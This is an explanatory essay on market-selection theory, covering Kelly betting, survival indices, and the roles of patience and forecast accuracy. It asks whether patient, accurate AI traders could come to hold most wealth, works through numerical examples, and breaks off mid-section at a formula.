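# Would patient AI traders come to own most wealth?

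## The question and the terms it needs

Market selection is the shift of wealth from some kinds of trader to others through trading and saving. Economists have argued since the 1950s that markets favour people who forecast well, and theorists later worked out when this is true and how patience affects it. Their results apply to any kind of trader, including the AI systems that now invest real money. An AI trader is an AI system that decides how to invest money, whoever legally owns that money. It does not age and has no household to support, and it may forecast better than the people it trades against.

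Suppose one such system runs a fund that holds one per cent of all the wealth in a large market. The fund has no retirement to pay for and reinvests nearly every dollar it earns. Its forecasts are slightly better than those of its rivals, but still often wrong. The rivals are ordinary investors, who sell shares to buy houses and support themselves in old age, and whose heirs divide what is left. To work out the fund's share of the market after 10, 50 or 200 years, we would also need to know how large its forecasting edge is, whether rivals can copy it, and who has the right to take money out.

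Funds of roughly this kind exist, though they are small. Numerai, an AI hedge fund in San Francisco, manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. This growth is not yet evidence of market selection, because a fund's assets grow when clients invest more as well as when its trades make money.

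### Beliefs, patience and wealth shares

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the mechanism using a market with two possible states of the world. Suppose the states are rain and dry weather on a fixed day each year. Before that day, people trade a rain claim, which pays one dollar if it rains, and a dry claim, which pays one dollar if it stays dry. Each pays nothing otherwise. Economists call such claims Arrow securities. A trader's *belief* is the probability it gives to each state. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60 per cent, the fund believes that, and its one rival believes the chance is 50 per cent.

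Each has $100 to invest. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that they value every doubling of their consumption equally. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their money between the claims in proportion to their beliefs, so the fund puts $60 on rain and $40 on dry, and the rival puts $50 on each. The price of the rain claim is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 55 cents. The dry claim costs 45 cents. If it rains, the fund collects about $109 and the rival $91. If it stays dry, the fund collects $89 and the rival $111.

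The fund's *wealth share*, the fraction of the market's wealth that it holds, therefore goes from 50 per cent to about 55 after rain, or to about 44 after a dry day. Although the fund is the better forecaster, it loses more on a dry day than it gains on a wet one, and it comes out slightly ahead only because wet days are more common. Rain multiplies the ratio of the fund's wealth to the rival's by 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.8, so ten years with six wet days raise the ratio from 1 to about 1.22 and leave the fund with 55 per cent of the market. The *growth gap*, the difference between the two traders' average logarithmic growth rates, is about 0.02 a year.

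As the fund's share of wealth grows, its opinion gets more weight in the average, and the price of the rain claim drifts from 55 cents towards 60. Blume and Easley distinguish two effects elsewhere. At any one date a price balances the traders' opinions, while over many dates trade selects among those opinions by making some of their holders richer. Economists were interested in market selection mainly because this second effect could make prices accurate even if most people forecast badly.

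So far both traders have saved at the same rate. The *discount factor* is the weight a trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and the closer it is to one, the more patient the trader. In this example, a trader with a discount factor of 0.96 consumes 4 per cent of its wealth each year and invests the rest, while a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 consumes 1 per cent. Because discounting compounds, the first trader gives consumption fifty years away 13 per cent of the weight it gives consumption today, and the second gives it about 60 per cent. An AI-managed fund's consumption is whatever leaves the fund for good, such as payouts to its owners or the bill for its computing. The fund in the opening story has a discount factor near one and slightly better beliefs, two advantages that theorists combine into a single survival index.

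Blume and Easley say that a trader *vanishes* if its consumption tends to zero over time, *survives* if it does not, and *dominates* if its share of consumption tends to one. A vanishing trader is not bankrupt, because it still owns something at every date. Survival is a weak condition, because a trader who repeatedly falls to a thousandth of the market and climbs back to a third survives. So do the traders Blume and Easley call negligible, who keep returning to a given share of consumption, but so rarely that the fraction of time they spend there tends to zero. All three terms describe what happens in the limit, not by any particular date, so a theorem that the fund dominates is compatible with the fund holding 2 per cent of the market in year 50.

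The weather market is *complete* because traders can buy a claim that pays only in a given state, for every possible state, so they can bet on any opinion they hold. A complete market does not need a separate claim for every state if traders can build the missing ones. For example, suppose a share in an umbrella maker pays $2 if it rains and $1 if it does not. A trader who buys the share and borrows against the certain $1 has a claim that pays $1 only if it rains. If traders can buy only a savings account that pays the same in all weathers, the market is *incomplete*. The fund and its rival still disagree about rain but cannot bet on it, so the better forecast earns nothing, though the fund's thrift still counts. Real markets lie between these two cases; hardly anyone, for instance, can sell a claim on thirty years of future wages. The distinction matters because *If You're so Smart, why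 Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves its central result for complete markets and shows that it can fail in incomplete ones.

### How the idea arose

The argument was first made about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) wanted an economics that did not require managers to know how to maximise profit, because he thought profit maximisation was meaningless as a guide to action when the future is uncertain. He argued instead that firms that realise profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, however they made their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travellers will be, although none of them planned anything.

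Two of Alchian's remarks apply directly to AI traders. The first is that selection rewards relative advantage, so the fund only needs to be better than whoever else is in the market. The second is that luck alone can produce long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A business that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many businesses started.

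Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote. He wrote that a firm will gain resources if it happens to act as an informed profit-maximiser would, whatever drives its decisions. Otherwise it will lose resources unless outsiders keep it going. He concluded that economists could keep assuming maximisation. Friedman applied similar reasoning to currency speculators, as Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* recounts: those who sell when a currency is cheap and buy when it is expensive lose money and soon have to find other work. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the real reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should build their theory on selection and see what follows.

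Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors in 1964. He reasoned that any group that forecast share prices consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, and that its forecasts would then have more influence on prices, bringing them closer to true values. This is the same process that moves the price of the rain claim towards 60 cents, described without the arithmetic. Eugene Fama gave a less direct version in 1965. He held that sophisticated traders can recognise when a share's price is running above its real worth, and that enough of them may prevent bubbles from forming. Fama did not say where enough sophisticated traders would come from. Selection offers an answer, since it would keep moving money to them.

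None of these writers proved anything about markets for assets, yet economists used the argument to defend models in which investors hold correct beliefs and prices are accurate. Blume and Easley remark that the profession had long accepted it "without any apparent justification". The argument can fail because a good forecaster may spend the winnings. It can also fail because prices move as wealth moves, so a rule that wins at today's prices may lose at the prices its own success brings about. Even for firms, Friedman's conclusion proved wrong in one respect. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, because it keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, and a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve.

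Another difficulty came from research on "noise traders", who trade on worthless signals. Bradford De Long and colleagues found in 1990 that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns than accurate ones, because their mistakes lead them to take more risk. Expected return is the wrong measure of who lasts, however, so this finding is less damaging to Cootner than it looks. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin that either triples the stake or takes all of it. The average return is 50 per cent a round, but after ten rounds only one such gambler in 1,024, on average, has any money left. To find the right measure, researchers had to model a market in which traders set prices by trading with each other, and track how the traders' wealth changed. Blume and Easley began thinking about this in 1981 and named the idea the market selection hypothesis. Beker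 (2023), in *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, states it as the claim that trade in financial markets redistributes wealth until those whose beliefs are closest to the truth dominate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, supplied one of the main proofs.

### Four meanings of "AI traders own wealth"

An AI may only give advice, as at Poesis, an asset manager in Menlo Park. According to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026), its AI agents do research and propose trades in 80 to 100 large American companies, and the investment team approves every trade before it goes through. How much the team still decides depends on how often it rejects a proposal, and if it never does, the AI is in effect the manager.

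Or the AI may manage a client's money outright. AI handles every trade at Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund that is opening to investors, according to Knab (2026), in *No human in the loop*. Small investors have begun to do the same. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans handing their share portfolios to AI agents. Some services allow both advice and management. Scalable Capital, a Munich bank with more than a million customers, lets them link their accounts to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse their holdings and execute trades, according to Faridi (2026), in *Scalable Capital To Allow AI Agents To Manage Investment Portfolios*. Some clients may use the link only for advice, while others may leave the trading to the AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likewise suggests that an AI "proxy" might make recommendations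 or decisions for a human consumer.

A larger step is for the AI to run a company or fund that holds assets, deciding what to pay out as well as what to buy. Institutional Investor's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* (2026) revisits its author's February 2025 argument that AI agents could in theory replace nearly every function of an asset manager, including the chief executive. People would still own the shares of such a firm. Finally, an AI could itself be the legal owner, with no human beneficiary. The law would have to let software hold property, as it lets companies do.

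The theorems are about control of saving and investment. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes one standard set-up, in which a trader consists of the income it receives, a savings rule and a portfolio rule. The savings rule sets what fraction of its wealth it invests at each date, and the portfolio rule sets how it divides that sum among the available claims. The equations don't include legal title. If pension savers legally owned all the money that AI traders managed, and that money grew to exceed all other wealth, the AI traders would control most wealth without owning any of it.

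Different parties can also set the two rules. If an AI picks the trades and its clients decide when to withdraw, the account counts in the theory as a single trader with the AI's beliefs and the clients' patience. The fund in the opening story needs a rarer arrangement, in which whoever has the right to withdraw money declines to do so for as long as two hundred years. Legal ownership still matters indirectly, because the right to withdraw normally belongs to the owner.

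### What each kind of evidence can contribute

A proof establishes what must happen in any market that meets its assumptions, but not whether an actual market meets them. Calibrated models use measured figures for returns, risk and saving to estimate how many years a long-run result would take, and the estimate is only as reliable as those figures. Experiments can test whether AI systems are in fact patient or accurate, and researchers can now build small markets to do so. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), for example, AI agents bet against one another. Trading records involve real money and real opponents, but most are short, and as with Borel's Parisians, a few good years may reflect luck rather than skill. The only evidence covering anything like the 200 years in the opening question is the history of trusts, endowments and other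 patient owners, nearly all of it under human management.

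## What the theorems prove about accurate traders

The oldest of these proofs concerns a gambler betting at fixed odds. Economists later extended it to markets, where the bettors' own money sets the odds.

### The Kelly rule

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before the public learns them. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can bet at even odds, winning or losing a dollar for each dollar staked. But the wire is noisy, and some of the results are wrong. Suppose 55 per cent are right. How much should the gambler bet on each game?

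Betting everything gives the highest average wealth, but as with the coin gambler described earlier, anyone who carries on indefinitely is certain to go broke. Kelly therefore looked at gamblers who stake the same fraction *f* of their wealth every time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In a long series about 55 per cent of the bets win, so the average logarithmic growth rate per bet is

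G(*f*) = 0.55 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.45 ln(1 − *f*).

The average logarithmic growth rate of wealth is highest where 0.55/(1 + *f*) equals 0.45/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.10. At even odds, the best fraction to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The *Kelly rule* is to size bets to maximise this growth rate. Here it yields growth of about 0.005 per bet, enough to double the gambler's money roughly every 138 bets.

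| Stake | Average gain per bet | Growth rate per bet | $100 after 55 wins and 45 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.0038 | $146 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0050 | $165 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.0001 | $99 |
| 30% | 3% | −0.0162 | $20 |

The gambler who stakes 20 per cent has the same information as the one who stakes 10 per cent and gains twice as much per bet on average, yet his wealth doesn't grow in the long run. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage noticed that games like this have a critical fraction, and anyone who regularly stakes more than that will see their wealth shrink towards zero. In this game the critical fraction is just under 20 per cent. So an AI trader can have the best forecasts in the market and still lose money because it bets too much. Betting too little does far less harm, since half the Kelly stake keeps three quarters of the growth.

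Kelly also described the rule in a way that carries over to markets. Suppose the gambler bets all his money, with 55 per cent on the team the wire names and 45 per cent on the other. At even odds most of this cancels out, and the result is the same as staking 10 per cent on the first team. Kelly showed that dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities is best at any odds, so the gambler "ignores the posted odds". This holds only if the track keeps nothing. If a winning dollar returned $1.80 instead of $2, the gambler should not bet at all, because a dollar staked on the named team would return 99 cents on average. Fees and commissions can wipe out a trader's small forecasting edge in the same way.

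Kelly compared his gambler only with others who always bet a fixed fraction of their money. In 1961 Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, let rivals adjust their bets in response to everything that had happened so far. He proved that the Kelly bettor's fortune almost surely becomes infinitely larger than a rival's, unless the rival's bets come to resemble the Kelly bets. He also proved that, as a target fortune grows, no other strategy reaches it sooner on average. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended these results and showed that, at every finite date, the expected ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most one. A rival who starts with the same fortune therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever having ten times as much as the Kelly bettor.

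These theorems don't prove that the Kelly bettor will be ahead soon. After 100 bets, the gambler who stakes 10 per cent has only about a 69 per cent chance of leading the one who stakes 20 per cent. After 1,000 bets, the chance is about 95 per cent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be very long for risky investments, such as business ventures and undiversified speculative shares, and moderate for low-risk ones.

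### Samuelson's objection

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost surely end up richer than him. He did not see this as a reason to give up his own taste for risk.

For an investor who values money by its square root, four times the wealth is worth twice as much. This investor's best stake on Kelly's 55 per cent bet is 19.8 per cent of his wealth, however many rounds he plays. His wealth will typically hardly grow, but he accepts this in return for a small chance of an enormous fortune. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, show that when people maximise expected utility over long horizons, their best choice usually depends on one or two patterns of luck that almost never occur. The square-root investor bets as a Kelly bettor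 would if the wire were right 60 per cent of the time, although the chance of winning at least 600 of 1,000 bets is below one in a thousand. Investors more cautious than a Kelly bettor prepare for improbably bad luck and stake less than he would.

Samuelson's point is a good argument against telling everybody to follow Kelly. It does not affect the claim about market selection, which concerns who ends up rich, whether or not they are happy with their bets. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2008) write in *Evolutionary Finance* that their approach lets "money speak louder than happiness". The objection still matters for AI traders because someone has to choose how much risk they take. An AI that faithfully follows a cautious client's wishes gives up growth, and it may fall behind a system with the same forecasts that is instructed only to maximise growth.

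### A market of Kelly bettors

Breiman's gambler plays against an "infinitely wealthy friend" who matches any bet. A market trader wins money from other traders instead, and as it gets richer, its own trades move prices against it. The two-state model of Blume and Easley includes both effects. It uses the rain and dry claims described earlier and assumes that all traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each consumes the same fraction of its wealth and reinvests the rest.

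Each trader splits its investment according to its beliefs, as Kelly's gambler does, and the price of each claim is again the average belief, weighted by wealth. Once the weather is known, each trader's invested wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the price of that claim. To compare an AI trader with its rivals, divide one result by the other. The price cancels, which leaves

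new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × (AI's probability of what happened ÷ rivals' probability of what happened).

This is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. A statistician who is unsure whether the chance of rain is 0.50 or 0.55 might start by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. Each time she sees the weather, she multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by the ratio in brackets. Her probabilities for the hypotheses correspond to the traders' wealth shares, and her forecast of rain corresponds to the price. Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner. Its price becomes more accurate even if no trader ever changes its mind, because the traders who are wrong lose money. Researchers have since tested this result on markets of AI agents.

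Now suppose the true chance of rain is 0.50. The AI estimates it correctly, while everyone else believes it is 0.55. The AI starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, so the rain claim costs 54.95 cents. If it rains, the AI's share falls to 0.91 per cent, and if it stays dry, the share rises to 1.11 per cent. The two outcomes are equally likely, but the rise is slightly larger than the fall.

### Relative entropy and the size of the advantage

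*Relative entropy* measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. If the true chance of rain is *p* and a trader believes it is *b*, the relative entropy of its beliefs is

*p* ln(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)).

A trader's relative entropy is zero if its belief is correct and positive otherwise. In the logarithmic model with equal patience, the growth gap between two traders is the difference between their relative entropies. The AI's is zero and its rivals' is 0.5 ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.005, so the AI gains on them at that average rate per round. This matches the gambler's growth rate because both come from an error of five percentage points near even odds.

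To go from 1 per cent of the market to half, the AI has to raise the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's from 1/99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing that by the growth gap gives about 914 rounds. The AI spends more than half of these, about 477 rounds, getting from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

Luck makes the AI's share of wealth fluctuate widely. After 914 rounds, the share has an even chance of being between 11 and 89 per cent, and about one chance in 15 of being below the 1 per cent it started with. An observer who saw only the wealth shares could easily mistake a good forecaster for a bad one.

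For small errors, relative entropy grows with the square of the error. If the rivals improved their belief from 0.55 to 0.525, they would halve their error and cut the AI's advantage to a quarter, so it would need nearly 3,700 rounds to reach half the market. If they copied the AI's forecast when it had 10 per cent of the market, its share would stay at 10 per cent, because traders with the same beliefs make the same bets and win or lose together. The AI's eventual share therefore depends on how long its advantage lasts as well as how large it is.

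Since only relative advantage counts, an AI that believed 0.52 would still take half the market in about 1,090 rounds. The price of the rain claim would then settle at 52 cents, and the market would stay wrong for good, because nobody in it has a better forecast to bet on. In this model the market becomes as accurate as its best trader and no more. (With unequal patience even this can fail, because a thriftier trader can make up for worse beliefs.)

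Equal and opposite errors do not make the price settle at the correct value. Suppose the AI puts the probability at 0.45 and everyone else puts it at 0.55, while the truth is still 0.50. If each side has half the wealth, the price is right. But both sides are equally far from the truth, so neither has a growth advantage, and the ratio of their wealth changes at random. Blume and Easley prove that in such cases each side repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the wealth, so the price keeps swinging between roughly 45 and 55 cents.

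The theory also covers traders who revise their forecasts. If two Bayesian traders both eventually learn the truth, the one with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learns it faster, and Blume and Easley show that the slower one vanishes. But learning faster is a much smaller advantage than having permanently more accurate beliefs. If the slower trader has one extra quantity to estimate, the ratio of the faster trader's wealth to the slower trader's grows only as the square root of time. For that ratio to grow 99-fold, the market would have to run for nearly 10,000 times as long as it already had. An AI that learns faster than people but ends up with the same beliefs would therefore gain very little from selection on any human timescale.

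Bet size matters here, as it did for the gambler. If rivals hold nearly all the wealth and the rain claim costs about 55 cents, an AI that knows the chance of rain is 50 per cent should split its money evenly. If it instead puts 45 per cent on rain and 55 per cent on dry weather, its bets are as far from the truth as its rivals' are, and its growth gap is zero. If it bets even more boldly, it loses ground. Bottazzi and Dindo (2014), in *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules*, recount that Blume and Easley constructed markets in 1992 in which the best-informed trader vanishes because it does not use the logarithmic rule.

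Savings rates were fixed in those markets. Sandroni proved a stronger version, as did Blume and Easley. If traders also choose how much to save, and all of them plan optimally in a complete market where total resources stay within fixed bounds, taste for risk no longer affects who survives. The earlier result may be more relevant to actual AI traders, because whoever picks a client's investments often has no say in how much the client saves.

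### Markets in ordinary shares

The weather market offers a claim on every state, but stock markets mostly trade shares, which last for years and pay something in many states. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé model a stock market in *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*. The number of shares is fixed, dividends are random, and supply and demand set prices in every period. Each investor keeps a fixed percentage of their money in each company. Nobody can borrow or sell short, and everyone consumes the same fraction of their wealth, so nobody can gain on the others by saving more.

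The theorems prove that exactly one set of percentages is "globally evolutionarily stable". If some investors use it and everyone else uses something different, only the first group survives, however little it owned at first. Investors using these percentages divide their money among companies in proportion to the dividends they expect each to pay. The survey by Evstigneev and colleagues calls this the *generalised Kelly rule*.

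Suppose two companies are expected to pay 60 and 40 per cent of all dividends. The rule is to hold 60 per cent of one's money in the first and 40 per cent in the second, whatever their prices. If other investors have pushed the second company up to 55 per cent of the market's value, an investor who follows the rule with 1 per cent of the market's wealth owns more than 1 per cent of the first company, and can expect to collect about 1.09 per cent of all dividends. As such investors get richer, they push prices towards a ratio of 60 to 40, and the extra income disappears. Investors who hold the whole market are a special case, because they make no bets that others could win from them.

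An investor needs little information to apply a rule of this type. Zhitlukhin (2021), in *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices*, studies assets that pay once and expire. He shows that an investor can keep its share of wealth above some positive level in two steps. It works out what prices would be if its own money alone set them, then chooses the portfolio that maximises growth at those prices. It can ignore the actual prices and its rivals' strategies. Any rival that also survives must end up investing in nearly the same way. Evstigneev, Hens and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets*, also find a strategy that survives whatever the other players do, under very general assumptions.

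The investor does need the correct probabilities of future payouts, which are hard to get. Bottazzi and Dindo point out that the results on the generalised Kelly rule leave open what happens if nobody has these probabilities, or if investors base their decisions on prices. With price-based rules, there may be no overall winner. Each of two rules may grow faster at the prices the other sets, so neither can take over. In other cases, each does better at its own prices, and whichever gets close to owning everything tends to stay there. An AI that trades on price patterns could therefore beat today's market without being able to take it over.

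### Traders with better information

So far the traders have had different opinions and have learned nothing from each other's trades. An AI's advantage might instead come from information, for instance because it reads every company filing within seconds. Its trades can then reveal some of that information to others. If it buys a share because it has found good news, the price goes up, and other traders can guess that somebody knows something. In the extreme case, where prices reveal everything the informed traders know, having the information brings no advantage.

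George Mailath and Alvaro Sandroni examined the case in between in 2003. Their traders have logarithmic utility and receive signals of differing quality about the state of the world. Noise traders make these signals harder to read from prices. Under some conditions, the better-informed traders drive out the less well-informed. Both the amount of noise and the quality of the information affect survival. Blume and Easley call this a good first step but "a very elaborate example", so their result is weaker support for AI dominance than the theorems about beliefs.

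Emanuela Sciubba showed in 2005 that uninformed traders survive when informed traders have to pay for their information. An AI trader has to pay for data and computing, while its rivals can watch prices to learn some of what it has found.

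## What the theorems prove about patient traders, and how fast they gain

The accurate traders in the rain market gained on rivals who saved at the same rate. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had considered the opposite case, in which people differ only in how patient they are. At the end of a paper on how much a nation should save, he conjectured that society would divide into two classes. The thrifty would reach the highest standard of living available, and everyone else would live at subsistence level.

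### Patience alone

Robert Becker proved a version of this conjecture in 1980. The households in his model earn wages, save by owning capital such as machines, and cannot borrow against future wages. Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.99 and the rest have 0.96. The patient household keeps its capital steady when capital earns about 1 per cent a year, because 0.99 × 1.0101 = 1. At any higher return it saves more, and the extra capital lowers the return. The other households would need a return of about 4.2 per cent to keep their capital, so they sell it and spend the proceeds. When holdings stop changing, capital earns about 1 per cent, the most patient household owns all of it, and the others live on their wages. Becker did not estimate how long an economy would take to reach that point.

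The impatient households keep their wages only because they cannot borrow against future pay. If they could borrow freely, they would spend their future wages early and then pay their creditors a growing share of each year's wages. In a complete market people can borrow this way, and the consumption of the less patient tends to zero.

Becker's result assumes that people stay equally patient as they get richer. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey showed in 1984 that if people grow less patient as their consumption rises, the economy can settle at a stable distribution of wealth in which everybody owns something. Suppose the owners of an AI-run fund have a discount factor of 0.99 when they own almost nothing, and that it falls in a straight line to 0.96 as their share of wealth approaches 100 per cent. Everyone else has a discount factor of 0.97. The fund then gains until it holds two thirds of all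 wealth, when its owners are as patient as everyone else. If something pushes its share above two thirds, its owners become less patient than everyone else and spend until the share falls back.

There is not much evidence that people become less patient as they get richer. Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in 2004 that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of their income, which if anything suggests the reverse. A fund whose rules fix its payout at 1 per cent of its assets does not become less patient as it grows, unless someone changes the rules.

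### The survival index

Becker's households face no uncertainty, so they have nothing to forecast. Sandroni proved that accurate traders prosper most when all traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley let both patience and beliefs differ, and proved that in a complete market only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

Their theorem assumes a finite number of traders, each of which lives forever and maximises its expected utility, discounted over time. A trader's marginal utility, the value it places on one more dollar of consumption, must rise without limit as its consumption approaches zero. The total available for consumption must stay between two fixed positive bounds. No trader may rule out something that can happen. In the simplest version, each round is an independent draw with the same probabilities, like the weather in the rain market.

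A trader's *survival index* is then

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of its beliefs.

Both terms are zero at best, so the index is never positive, and a trader raises it by being more patient or more accurate. The theorem is that any trader whose index is lower than somebody else's almost surely vanishes. Blume and Easley show that similar indices work when today's weather affects tomorrow's. These use the trader's average forecast error, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs.

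The proof compares two traders, here an AI and a rival. In a complete market both can buy consumption for any future date and any sequence of weather up to that date, and both pay the same price for it. Each plans its spending so that the last dollar is worth the same wherever it goes. For consumption at date *t* after a particular history, this requires

(discount factor)^*t* × believed probability of that history × marginal utility = constant × price.

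The constant differs between traders, because it depends on how rich each was at the start, but it does not change over time. Dividing one trader's equation by the other's removes the price:

rival's marginal utility ÷ AI's marginal utility = *k* × (β_AI ÷ β_rival)^*t* × (*P*_AI ÷ *P*_rival).

Here β is a trader's discount factor, *P* is the probability it gave in advance to everything that has happened so far, and *k* is a fixed number. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the last ratio grows on average by the rival's relative entropy minus the AI's per round. With the discount factors included, the logarithm of the whole right-hand side grows on average by the difference between the two survival indices per round.

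If the AI has the higher index, the ratio of the rival's marginal utility to the AI's therefore grows without limit. The AI's marginal utility cannot fall to zero, because the AI can never consume more than the whole market's resources, which are bounded. So the rival's marginal utility must grow without limit, which happens only if the rival's consumption tends to zero.

The lower bound on resources matters for who survives. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that at any time at least one trader must be consuming an equal share or more of the guaranteed minimum. A trader whose marginal utility keeps returning to within a fixed distance of everyone else's therefore cannot vanish.

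### Why attitudes to risk drop out

Attitudes to risk affect only the marginal utilities on the left of the equation. A cautious trader's marginal utility rises more steeply than a bold trader's as consumption falls, but both become infinite only at zero consumption. This is consistent with the earlier finding that an investor who bets too much can fail to grow wealthier despite having the best information, because traders in the theorem can also change how much they save.

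Suppose an investor who values money by its square root knows that the chance of rain is 55 per cent, while rivals holding nearly all the wealth think it is 50. She bets 19.8 per cent of her wealth each round. If she saved at the same rate as her rivals, her wealth would hardly grow relative to theirs, but the good odds also lead her to save more. If everyone's discount factor is 0.96, her rivals, who have logarithmic utility, spend 4 per cent of their wealth each round and she spends about 3. This extra saving makes her wealth grow by about 1 per cent a round relative to theirs.

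Attitudes to risk still affect how fast this happens. Economists often measure caution by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. If two traders both have a relative risk aversion of 3, the gap between their consumption grows a third as fast as it would with logarithmic utility, so the loser's share of consumption still shrinks toward zero but takes three times as long.

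### How much patience can make up for bad forecasts

Suppose the traders bet once a year on whether it will rain, and the true chance is 50 per cent. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 believes the chance is 55 per cent. Its rivals know the true chance but have a discount factor of 0.96. The AI's survival index is about −0.015 and theirs is −0.041, so the rivals' share of wealth falls towards zero.

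The AI could believe the chance of rain was anything up to about 62 per cent and still drive them out. If it believed 62 per cent, the price of the rain claim would eventually settle at 62 cents, even though people who knew the true probability had been in the market from the start. Blume and Easley prove that, in general, prices converge to the beliefs of the trader with the highest index, even if that trader forecasts worse than others it has driven out. Cootner's argument that selection brings prices closer to true values therefore holds only if traders are equally patient, or at least not too unequal in patience.

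With four or more possible states, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. This can happen to an accurate trader surrounded by more patient traders who are wrong in different directions. Whichever way a long run of luck goes, one of the others has bet more heavily on it, so the accurate trader is never the best placed. Exact ties are unlikely in practice.

The balance between patience and accuracy depends on how often traders bet. If the same traders bet 250 times a year, they discount very little between bets, but the worse forecaster still loses wealth on average with each bet. The patient AI then survives only if it puts the probability below about 50.8 per cent.

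### How many years it takes

With logarithmic utility, the difference between two traders' survival indices is also the difference between the growth rates of their wealth. If they have identical beliefs and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96, that difference is ln(0.99/0.96), or about 0.031 a year. At that rate, the more patient trader takes about 149 years to go from 1 per cent of the market to half.

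The table applies this to a fund that starts with 1 per cent of all wealth. The accuracy rows use the same five-point forecasting error as before and give the typical result, ignoring luck.

| The fund's advantage | Growth gap per year | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 against 0.98 | 0.010 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 453 |
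| Discount factor 0.99 against 0.96 | 0.031 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 83% | 149 |
| Better forecasts, one bet a year | 0.005 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 914 |
| Better forecasts, 250 bets a year | 1.26 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.7 |

The patient fund gains about 3 per cent a year on its rivals whether it trades every second or never, and if everyone has the same beliefs, luck doesn't affect this gain. The gain from more accurate forecasts depends on the number and size of bets. If a fund with better forecasts would take nine centuries to win half the market at one bet a year, it would take less than four years at 250 bets a year.

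The four-year figure is unrealistic as a forecast because it requires the fund to bet its whole wealth every day. If rivals price the rain claim at 55 cents and the fund divides its money equally between rain and dry weather, it in effect stakes 9 per cent of its wealth on dry weather. It loses 9 per cent on a wet day and gains 11 per cent on a dry one, whereas the American stock market typically moves by about 1 per cent in a day. Its rivals would also have to accept bets of this size every trading day, on events unrelated to each other, without noticing that they were losing.

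The fund gains much more slowly when its bets are smaller. If it can find people to take the other side of only 0.1% of its wealth each day, its growth gap starts at about 0.028 a year, slightly less than the gap from the difference between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.96. An AI trader's forecasting edge can therefore add much more to its growth than its patience does, or much less, depending on how many good bets it can find and how much money others will bet against it.

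### What calibrated models add

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies investors who are wrong about the average growth rate of the economy, trading against others who have it right. If everyone has the same preferences, the mistaken investors eventually lose out, but Yan finds this selection excessively slow. Total resources grow in his model, so risk aversion enters the survival index along with patience and accuracy. (He defines the index the other way up, so the investor with the lowest one survives.)

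A rough calculation explains why such mistakes cost so little. For investors with logarithmic utility who can trade continuously, the growth gap caused by a wrong estimate of an asset's average return is

½ × (error ÷ volatility)².

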